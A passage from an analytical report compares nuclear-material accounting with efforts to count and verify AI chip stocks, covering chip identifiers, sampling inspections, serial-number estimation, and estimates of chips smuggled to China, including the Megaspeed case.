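The identifier is therefore good evidence of a die's origin but weak evidence of how many dies exist. An inspector who finds a die from the seventh wafer of lot 812 cannot tell from that number whether the factory made 900 lots or 9,000. Inspectors could use identifiers from many chips to estimate the total statistically, but only if they can find a suitable sample. An owner who hides chips also hides their identifiers, whereas hiding plutonium does not remove the evidence in the reactor's graphite.

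Transistor ageing is physically more like fluence. Transistors slow down slightly with use, especially at high temperatures and voltages, so careful measurements might indicate how heavily someone has used a chip. But this change occurs in the chip, not in the equipment that made it, so a warehouse of unused chips would show almost no ageing, however many it contained.

Factory logs grow with output because a foundry tracks each wafer through production, but people can edit them. Cankaya worries that a factory employee could help smugglers by deleting chips from the database, and cites the detention of current and former TSMC employees in August 2025 over alleged theft of manufacturing secrets. Investigators found that the employees had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on company screens. The case is evidence that insiders can copy secrets, but changing production records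 without leaving a trace would take a different kind of access.

Residues or wear inside chipmaking machines might indicate how much a factory has produced, but this is unproven. Even if it worked, it would probably show how many wafers were processed, not how many AI chips were made, because the same machines can also make phone processors.

These candidates all depend on a record that the chip factory makes separately from the die, so someone who controls the factory can leave it out. A reactor operator cannot run the reactor without leaving a trace, because the neutrons that produce plutonium also change the graphite.

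### Making production records harder to alter

Cankaya proposes protecting factory logs by having TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to its list of chip identifiers. The commitment is a short code that reveals nothing about the list but would no longer match if anyone changed it. Cankaya infers from normal industry practice that TSMC has such a list. TSMC has not confirmed this, although a large foundry would have trouble tracing defects without something similar.

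The commitment relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short code of fixed length. Changing one character produces a completely different code, and finding other data with the same code is practically impossible. TSMC would calculate a code for each chip's record. It would then join the codes in pairs and calculate a new code for each pair, repeating this until one code remained, which takes 20 rounds for about a million records. TSMC would publish the final code and keep the records private.

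Suppose that in January TSMC publishes a code computed from a list of 100,000 chips, and in June an employee deletes 500 of them from the list to hide a smuggled shipment. An inspector who recalculates the code from the shortened list will get a different result and know that someone has changed the list. TSMC could also prove that a particular chip was on the original list without revealing the others. For a list of a million chips, it would need to show only that chip's record and 20 other codes.

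But if the factory never entered the 500 chips in January, the code will still match the incomplete list, because the commitment proves only that nobody has altered the record since publication.

The published code does not even reveal how many chips are on the list, because it is the same length for a hundred records as for a hundred million. To count the chips, inspectors would need to see the list itself. They would also need to know what each die was for and whether it ended up in a working product. The factory writes identifiers before packaging, when some dies may still fail and others will share a package.

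Cankaya considers a false first record unlikely, because TSMC would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, without outsiders or potential whistleblowers noticing. This is a reasonable argument for chips TSMC has already made, and a good reason to publish a code soon. It is weaker for future production, because each new batch needs a new entry, and by then a government may have a strong motive to keep some chips off the list. A state that controls its own foundry could order an incomplete list from the start.

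Cankaya compares the proposal to the public logs of website security certificates, which use the same mathematics and have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. Google's Chrome browser requires certificates to be in these logs, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to a website. An unlogged AI chip would still work, but if inspectors found one in a data centre, its identifier would be strong evidence that the factory's list was incomplete.

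### How much chip analysts lose

Nuclear analysts can sample a reactor's graphite, an advantage chip analysts lack, but not every plutonium production reactor used graphite. All 13 of Russia's did, as did nine of the 14 American ones that Wood and colleagues list. The other five American reactors used heavy water to slow their neutrons, so there is no graphite to sample. Gasner and Glaser (2011), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, examined how to extend the approach to such reactors. Inspectors could sample permanent metal parts instead, but they are most likely to confuse plutonium production with tritium production in heavy-water reactors.

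If a state has dismantled a reactor, waste may be the best physical evidence left. In *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024) tested a computer method that uses isotopes in a reactor's waste to work out how the reactor had operated. The method identified the type of reactor correctly in 598 of 600 cases. But the cases were simulated, and the waste in each came from a single reactor. Real waste tanks may contain a mixture from many loads of fuel.

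The evidence for enriched uranium is weaker still. Fetter proposed measuring uranium-234, a rare isotope that enrichment removes from the tails along with uranium-235. Tails from weapons-grade production should contain about 9 per cent less uranium-234 than tails from ordinary reactor fuel, if both contain 0.2 per cent uranium-235. But the uranium-234 content of natural uranium also varies. *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants* (Sharp, 2013) gives one range in which the highest natural concentration is 18 per cent above the lowest, and a newer range in which it is 6 per cent above. Without a sample of the original uranium, an analyst could mistake natural variation between mines for evidence of what the plant produced.

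Sharp finds that the method can work well for a small plant if inspectors know what uranium went in and can examine all the tails. It would be extremely difficult for a programme as large as the American one, partly because operators re-enriched many of the tails.

Researchers disagree about how easily a state could hide tails, but both sides can be right because they consider different amounts. Fetter calculates that concealing a tenth of American HEU production would mean hiding 100,000 tons of tails. Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*, consider hiding containers trivially easy. A large American container holds about 14 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment. At 0.2 per cent uranium-235, the tails in one container could be left over from producing about 50 kilograms of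 weapons-grade uranium, enough for three or four warheads.

Connick and colleagues looked for evidence inside the enrichment equipment. Uranium gas gives off alpha particles, which permanently damage the plastic gaskets between pipes. In laboratory tests, the researchers could distinguish the radiation dose expected from weapons-grade production from that expected from reactor fuel. A single gasket would still be ambiguous, because producing about 280 times as much reactor fuel would cause the same damage. The tests also used plastic irradiated in a particle accelerator, not gaskets from a working plant. The work is still the nearest nuclear precedent for looking for residues in chipmaking machines. It came almost three decades after Fetter's proposal.

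Governments have made little public use of any of these methods. Britain and the United States held another joint exercise in 2022, and the United States held one with Canada in 2021. But Göttsche found no national declaration of fissile material that mentions using nuclear archaeology.

The lack of a physical trace matters less for commercially made chips, which leave records at several companies, than for chips made under a single government's control. Inspectors who distrusted such a government's plutonium figures could ask to drill into its reactors, but they would have no comparable test for a chip plant.

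## Weighing material and counting chips

A chip factory keeps no physical trace of its past output, but finished chips are easier to account for than fissile material because each one is a separate object. Nuclear plants use two kinds of accounting. In bulk accounting, staff weigh and analyse loose material such as powders and solutions, so every entry has some measurement error. In item accounting, they count separate objects and check each one's identity against a list.

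Most large nuclear programmes require both counting items and measuring material. IAEA inspectors use serial numbers to track assemblies of fuel rods, as Baker notes. But once a reprocessing plant dissolves the rods, their plutonium is in a liquid and has to be measured. AI chips, by contrast, can be counted as individual items from packaging until they are destroyed.

### Why plutonium accounts rarely balance

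Suppose a plant weighs 1,000 batches of plutonium a year, each of 8 kilograms, and nobody hides any of it. Each weighing is off by about 0.5 per cent, or 40 grams. If the errors are random, most of them cancel, and the year's total is off by only about 1.3 kilograms (40 grams times the square root of 1,000). If the scale always reads 0.5 per cent low, the errors add up, and the plant has 40 kilograms more than its records show.

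The IAEA judges such errors against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear weapon. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for HEU, 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 it contains. The faulty scale's error is therefore five significant quantities.

Real plants have errors of about this size. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) put the inventory difference of reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1 per cent of what they process. A small plant handling 80 tons of spent power-reactor fuel a year would separate about 800 kilograms of plutonium, with an inventory difference of 4 to 8 kilograms. Some commercial plants can handle ten times as much fuel. Cochran concluded that a state with one of these larger plants could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection.

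Waste is even harder to measure than product. Göttsche cites one waste site at Hanford that may have contained 150 kilograms of plutonium, when earlier records put the amount at 27. For Hanford as a whole, the US government stated in 1996 that 1.1 tons had gone into waste, but a 2011 estimate was 4 tons. Plutonium also sticks to the inside of pipes and vessels, where it is hard to weigh.

Someone stealing bulk material can also take a little from many containers. If each of 1,000 cans loses 10 grams of plutonium, an inspector who counts the cans will still find all 1,000, although 10 kilograms is missing. IAEA inspectors therefore also weigh containers, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. AI chips cannot be stolen this way, because small pieces taken from many chips cannot be combined into working ones.

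### How a count goes wrong

Two careful people who count the chips in the same room should get the same number. Errors arise when they miss some chips, count others twice or disagree about what qualifies as a chip.

The number of Blackwell chips depends on the unit. Nvidia's "6 million" counted dies, two in each of 3 million packages. If Nvidia had sold all the packages in its most popular format, they would have made up 1.5 million "superchips", each of which joins two packages to an ordinary processor, or about 42,000 racks. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.54 million packages was 460,000 below Nvidia's total, but an analyst who compared it with the 6 million would conclude that Epoch AI had missed more than half of the chips.

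Renting makes it easy to count chips twice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for five leading AI developers that add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Adding the developers' 6.1 million to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by then would inflate the total by about 30 per cent.

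Two accurate declarations can count the same chips twice. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and Anthropic as its user. If one company declared the chips it owned and the other declared the chips it used, the site's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents would appear twice. Similarly, when Nvidia sells a chip to a server maker, which then sells it to a cloud company, the chip appears in both sellers' sales figures.

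Omissions are harder to notice, because an auditor has no entry to check. Epoch AI's sales data leave out the smaller chip designers. Its estimates of chip ownership put everyone outside a few large groups under "Other", without a full breakdown, and do not explicitly model the number of chips smuggled into mainland China.

### The size of the two stocks

The world's 570 tons of separated plutonium amount to about 71,000 significant quantities. Its 1,240 tons of HEU amount to nearly 50,000 more, or somewhat fewer if only the uranium-235 is counted.

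For chips, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation by then if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

A rough calculation can update the sales total. Epoch AI's figures imply sales of about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, quarterly sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, companies would have sold another 19 million in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the total to about 39 million. The starting figures are rounded, so they are consistent with any total from 35 million to 44 million. Growth may also have slowed, though Epoch AI does not find the evidence for this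 statistically significant.

An analyst with a perfect count of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would probably have been missing about half of the cumulative total nine months later.

H100-equivalents are useful for measuring this growth, but an inspector in a data centre cannot count them directly. The inspector can count packages, identify each model and multiply each model's count by a figure from its specifications. Twenty million H100-equivalents could be 20 million H100s or about 8.7 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs.

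Computing capacity can also grow faster than the number of chips. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter, but their total computing capacity doubled because the newer models were more powerful.

Estimates of growth also depend on the specification used to compare chips. Measured in H100-equivalents, capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found much faster growth using an index of how well chips run AI agents. A government that declared only a total in H100-equivalents would give inspectors little to check. Inspectors would need the number of chips of each model at each site.

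### How large an error matters

The table divides several uncertainties by an amount that would matter. For chips, that amount is 100,000, roughly the capacity of the largest AI data centre in September 2024, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Uncertainty | Size | Amount that matters | Number of such amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plutonium inventory difference | 2.4 tons | 8 kg | 300 |
| US HEU inventory difference | About 3 tons | 25 kg | About 120 |
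| World production of weapon-usable uranium | 120 tons either way | 25 kg | About 4,800 |
| Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate | 460,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 4.6 |

The American plutonium account has an error of about 2.5 per cent of the stock expected from the records, compared with 15 per cent for the Blackwell estimate. But a weapon needs so little material that even the smaller error is enough plutonium for many weapons. The uncertainty in world uranium production, which Connick and colleagues equate to about 5,000 weapons, is larger still.

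These errors also have different origins. The US government could not reconcile 2.4 tons even with full access to its own plutonium and records. The error of 460,000 chips comes from an outside estimate, and Nvidia presumably knows much more precisely how many chips it sold. The gap of about 4,900 units in Cambricon's annual report is more comparable to the American figure because it came from the company's own count.

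The size of a significant quantity is also disputed. Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut its significant quantities by a factor of about eight. They estimated that a highly capable designer could get an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of TNT from 1 kilogram of plutonium. At 1 kilogram each, the American inventory difference would equal 2,400 significant quantities.

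Governments have not agreed on such a threshold for chips. Baker assumed that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. The Blackwell gap would cover 46 violations at the lower figure and 4.6 at the higher one. The IAEA has used its significant quantities since the late 1970s, but a chip threshold would need frequent revision. The largest AI data centre grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 690,000 in March 2026, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed for a given result.

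### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector can test a long list of chips by checking a small part of it. Baker describes a method proposed by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which the inspector picks identifiers at random from the list and the operator has to produce those chips.

Let f be the fraction of listed chips that are missing. A single random check then has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is there. For n independent checks, the probability that every chip is there is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. The probability P of finding at least one missing chip is whatever remains:

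**P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

Solving for the number of checks gives n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f), rounded up. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing (f = 0.01) and the inspector wants a 95 per cent chance of finding out (P = 0.95), n is 2.996 ÷ 0.01005, or about 298.1, so the inspector needs 299 checks.

| Share of listed chips missing | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
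|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The length of the list does not appear in the formula because, if 1 per cent of the chips are missing, each check has a 1 per cent chance of finding a missing one, however long the list is. The formula assumes the inspector may pick the same chip twice. An inspector who avoids repeats needs 258 checks for a list of 1,000 chips, 294 for 10,000 and 299 for a million.

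The length of the list matters again when inspectors are worried about a fixed number of chips. Ten thousand missing chips are 1 per cent of a million but 0.05 per cent of 20 million, and inspectors would need 5,990 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing them in the larger stock. As the world's stock grows, inspectors have to check more chips to rule out a hidden cluster of the same size.

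Inspectors also have to spread their checks over the whole list. If 100 data centres are each listed as holding 10,000 chips, but one is an empty building, an inspector who visits three at random and checks 100 chips in each has only a 3 per cent chance of discovering the fraud. Drawing 299 chips at random from the full list raises the chance to 95 per cent, but those chips would be spread over about 95 of the sites. Inspectors could easily spend more time travelling than checking chips.

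A missing chip does not prove cheating, since chips fail and staff forget to update records. If 0.5 per cent of the entries on an honest operator's list were out of date, inspectors who checked 299 entries would still have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one discrepancy. They would need either good records of repairs and removals or a larger sample to tell carelessness from diversion.

An operator might also say that the chosen chips had just left for another site. To limit this excuse, Baker suggests requiring each site to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them on. Reading the identifiers would stop an operator from presenting the same chip for two different entries.

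### Chips that never appear on the list

Inspectors who sample a list cannot find chips that its owner left off, however many checks they make. If a company has 1.1 million chips and accurately lists only a million of them, f is zero and so is the chance of detection. The 100,000 unlisted chips would be enough for a very large training run.

Baker therefore proposes separate inspections to find unlisted chips. Inspectors would pick chips from the racks in the server room and check whether their identifiers are on the list. They would also count the chips in each room, search areas that supposedly contain none, and watch the exits in case staff try to move chips before inspectors reach them.

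That works only at sites the inspectors know about and can enter. For other sites, Baker relies on the methods already used to look for secret nuclear plants and on the right to inspect suspicious locations.

### Estimating output from serial numbers

Serial numbers can sometimes reveal production that a maker has not declared. During the Second World War, Allied economists estimated German tank output from the serial numbers on captured tanks and their parts. Gearboxes were especially useful because their numbers ran in unbroken sequences. The economists estimated that Germany built 327 tanks in August 1942, while conventional intelligence suggested 1,550. German records later showed the true figure was 342.

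The calculation assumes that a maker numbers its products from 1 upwards and that an analyst sees a random sample of them. If the sample has k products and the highest serial number is m, the usual estimate of total output, N, is:

**N ≈ m + (m ÷ k) − 1**

With 20 serial numbers and a highest number of 950,000, the estimate is 950,000 + 47,500 − 1, or 997,499. The 20 numbers divide the range up to 950,000 into 20 gaps that average 47,500, and the gap between the highest number seen and the last one made should, on average, be about as long.

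The standard error is about 48,000, or 5 per cent. Output must be at least 950,000, and the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that it is below about 1.1 million. If chip serial numbers worked like tank serial numbers, twenty chips would give a much narrower range than most of Epoch AI's revenue-based estimates.

Chip identifiers often encode a lot and wafer instead of a running total, so an analyst would have to estimate the number of lots first. Suppose the highest lot number among 20 sampled dies is 760. The German tank formula gives 797 lots. With 25 wafers to a lot and 50 working dies to a wafer, that would be about 996,000 dies, or 498,000 chips with two dies each. An error in the assumed yield would change the chip estimate by the same proportion.

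The analyst would also have to know how to read the code and whether the foundry numbered its AI lots separately. If phone processors shared the sequence, the highest number would reflect the foundry's total output more than its output of AI chips. The samples would have to come from more than one data centre, because the owner of a single centre may have bought all its chips in the same few months. If those months were early in the production run, the estimate would be far too low.

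Most importantly, the method works only if any secret chips share a numbering sequence with chips the analyst can find. In that case, a single chip numbered 950,000 would disprove a declared total of 900,000, even if the maker had locked away every undeclared chip. But a maker could give secret chips their own sequence, or reserve the last lots for them, and the sample would show nothing unusual. It could also assign every number at random, which would cost very little. The method is therefore most promising for chips made before anyone had a reason to disguise the numbering.

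### What inspections would cost

Baker compared the cost of checking AI chips with that of IAEA inspections, using rough figures from 2023 and earlier.

| Measure | IAEA inspections | AI chips, on Baker's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of inspection | About 2,900 field inspections a year | 100 to 1,000 large data centres, fewer of them with advanced AI chips |
| Items examined each year | 25,000 seals and perhaps 140,000 other items | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
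| World output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% |

Baker concluded that the costs for chips would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, meaning less than ten times as high. Some of Baker's assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. The number of chips to examine comes from the same sampling mathematics, for a 90 per cent chance of detection and a stock of 2.5 billion chips. For a list of 20 million chips, inspectors would need only about 460 to 4,600 checks a year.

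To estimate the loss from interruptions, Baker assumed that AI chips produced all of the world's economic output and that checking one chip would put 100 out of use for a day. Even then, the loss was only three times the estimate for nuclear power. Measuring the material in a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors one or two weeks, and the operator usually has to shut the plant, whereas a data centre could keep most of its chips running while inspectors looked at a few.

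The estimate is less reassuring about inspection work beyond the random checks. It assumes that inspectors can verify a chip factory's output without stopping production, and Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. The number of chips to examine excludes any checked during searches for unlisted ones. Baker also suggests that inspectors might need to watch factory gates continuously, which takes far more staff than an occasional visit. When the United States and the Soviet Union did this at each other's missile assembly plants, they sent teams of 30 monitors to live nearby.

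## From past output to present holdings

To estimate a state's plutonium stock, an analyst mainly needs a good production total, because states usually keep the material they make for weapons. States have transferred highly enriched uranium more often. The United States, for example, supplied it to Britain and to research reactors.

Chip companies, by contrast, sell much of their output across borders, so even an exact count of the chips made would not show where they are. TSMC packages most AI chips in Taiwan, and American companies own most of them. A chip can also be in Malaysia, belong to a company in Singapore and be used by a customer in China. An analyst therefore has to decide whether "China's chips" means the chips located there, the chips Chinese companies own or the chips they use.

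### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates ownership by allocating its count of chips sold to individual buyers. Nvidia said that its five largest cloud and internet customers accounted for slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split such totals, and attributes about 21 per cent of the 2025 revenue to Microsoft, 13 per cent to Meta, and 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google.

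The largest customers' share of revenue slightly understates their share of chips, because they pay an estimated 5 to 10 per cent less per chip than others. If they make up half the market, a 10 per cent discount gives them about 6 per cent more chips per dollar than the average buyer. Epoch AI raises their chip counts to allow for this.

The evidence is much better for CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. It reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of power capacity for computing at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. It had therefore added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip. For 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated how much power each newer chip model needs and calculated that CoreWeave had added about 247,000 chips. Including chips not yet installed, it estimates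 CoreWeave's stock at 520,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 507,000 to 534,000.

That interval is probably too narrow, because Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China. The 490 megawatts added in 2025 would have supported about 333,000 chips if they were all H100s, but 236,000 if they were all B200s. Still, the estimate is consistent with CoreWeave's revenue. At typical rental prices the chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and the company's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

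Few owners disclose this much. Epoch AI attributes about 60 per cent of all Nvidia computing capacity to the five largest customers, and roughly a quarter of the total falls under "Other". Smaller cloud companies may own most of that quarter. According to Epoch AI, the rest includes research laboratories, businesses that buy their own chips, and government-backed projects owned mostly by companies. Most smuggled chips appear to pass through server makers or small Asian cloud companies, so diversion is most likely in the least documented part of the market.

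### How many chips smugglers took to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The sales figures already included the smuggled chips, which make up about 3 per cent of the world total, so smuggling does not change that total. It does make a large difference to China's total. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips the companies used abroad. The table adds the smuggled chips to that figure.

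| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.45 million | 20% |
| 660,000 | 1.82 million | 36% |
| 1.6 million | 2.76 million | 58% |

Epoch AI built two models of the same quantity. The diversion model tracks chips leaving legitimate supply chains. It starts from allegations in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of this computing capacity. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

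The model then makes two corrections, which in simplified form are:

**smuggled total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected**

The first correction lowers the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may have gone somewhere other than China. For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China. The second correction raises the total to allow for unreported smuggling.

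If 150,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total then depends on the detection rate. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent for this rate, with a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

The full diversion model gives a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about detection alone could produce almost that whole range. Epoch AI's general allowance for inaccurate reporting, which assumes that 61 to 94 per cent of what is alleged is true, changes the total by a factor of only about 1.5.

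No data show what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent). It argues that chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than it resembles drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. This is plausible for a company that kept books, but less so for a trader who moved a few dozen chips and disappeared.

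Small cases seem to go mostly unrecorded. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025. Together these were worth about $15 million, less than 1 per cent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case. C4ADS considers these figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents named.

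The resale model starts instead with the sellers in China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds the chips that buyers import directly. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Near the middle of these ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips. If sellers handle 82 per cent of the trade, the total including direct imports would be about 146,000.

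The estimate of the number of sellers comes mainly from journalists. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops offering the chips and spoke to 11. The sales figures are much less certain, because a few very large sellers could account for most of the trade. The Financial Times reported that one seller handled almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025. The resale model's median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

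Epoch AI combines the models by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion model. The combined interval starts at 290,000, above the low end of either model's range. Averaging narrows a range like this when the errors are independent, but these models share some evidence. Five cases appear in both lists, and some of the servers the Financial Times traced may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The low end of the combined estimate should therefore probably be lower.

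Other estimates offer only limited support because they are not fully independent of Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the think tank's method and several of its assumptions.

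US officials once put the number of restricted chips in China far lower, at about 25,000, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. That now looks too low, because prosecutors say Supermicro servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. At the average price in Epoch AI's list, those servers would have contained about 16,000 chips.

### The gap between Megaspeed's imports and its data centres

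According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Its case shows how an investigator can compare a company's imports with its holdings, and how hard any difference is to explain.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which reproduces a Bloomberg investigation. The import figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which is about 50,000 (37 per cent) fewer than Megaspeed had imported. More than half of the imported hardware was from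 the Blackwell generation, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips.

Nvidia did not find all the imported chips at the sites it catalogued, but this gap does not show that the missing chips were in China. They could have been in a warehouse, on their way to a data centre or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed could also have sold some of them legally to a company elsewhere.

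Timing might explain part of the gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that at least 17,544 of the imported chips arrived in November 2025. If Nvidia made its catalogue before then, these chips would account for about a third of the missing 50,000. The shipment's value is about $45,000 per chip, close to the usual price of a single Blackwell chip in a rack, so the customs figure is probably a count of individual chips rather than two-chip modules.

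Unopened equipment is also ambiguous. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, US officials inspecting a Malaysian site in late 2024 found servers still in their crates when they should have been running. The data centre might have been unfinished, or someone might have planned to ship the servers to China.

Power contracts could narrow down the possibilities. The same article reports that a Malaysian data-centre operator had reserved 65 to 68 megawatts for Megaspeed before dropping it as a tenant. At CoreWeave's figure of 1,472 watts per chip, that much power would run about 45,000 H100s, or fewer of the newer models. An investigator with the contracts for every site could calculate the maximum number of chips Megaspeed could have been running, but not how many it had in storage.

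### What investigators have learned since

Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had also checked warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips were there. Stanciuc reports two later findings that weaken these assurances. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. The figure Nvidia gave US officials for its partners' sales to Megaspeed was also 50,000 chips too low.

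If these are the same 50,000 chips, Nvidia's staff could have found every chip on their list and still missed all 50,000, because the list itself would have been wrong. Inspecting the listed chips more carefully would not have revealed the error. The doubts about the site visits raise the separate possibility that Megaspeed had fewer than 86,000 chips at its sites, which would make the gap larger than 50,000.

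The sales records conflict too. Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, five months before the November imports. The chips may have come from a server maker that had bought them earlier, but nobody has publicly explained the delivery.

Several investigations could now settle some of this. The US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed in November 2026 that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) notes no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November.

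Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported its chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)). Export records would be the most direct records to compare with the import records, unless someone falsified them. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). A census that lists serial numbers would be much more useful than another total, because investigators could compare it with Nvidia's records chip by chip.

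Few chips turned up in China at first. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. According to *Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in Shanghai* (Faisal, 2026), the system had 72 chips, and its manufacturer, Gigabyte of Taiwan, used serial numbers to trace it to a shipment sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

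This is good evidence that restricted chips moved from Malaysia to China. It does not establish that Megaspeed was the customer, and 72 chips would be only 0.14 per cent of the missing 50,000. The location of the missing chips affects the national estimate because Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of allegations. If all 50,000 turned out to be in Malaysian warehouses, the list would shrink by 39 per cent.

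Even then, Chinese companies might be using the chips. Megaspeed rents capacity at many of its Southeast Asian sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. US rules generally allowed such rentals in April 2026, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimate.

### Where the rest of the chips are

Public information about where AI chips are is sparse, even for chips that nobody has smuggled. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, tried to list the world's large AI computing systems. They searched the web in consecutive 12-day periods from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract possible systems from more than 20,000 websites, and then looked for details of each one. Their database of about 500 systems covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025.

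Coverage was also very uneven.

| Group | Estimated share in the database |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100s | About 12% |
| Google's TPUs | Less than 4% |
| Nvidia chips designed for sale in China | About 2% |
| Meta's chips | 43% |
| Microsoft's chips | 20% |
| Amazon's cloud division | 10% |

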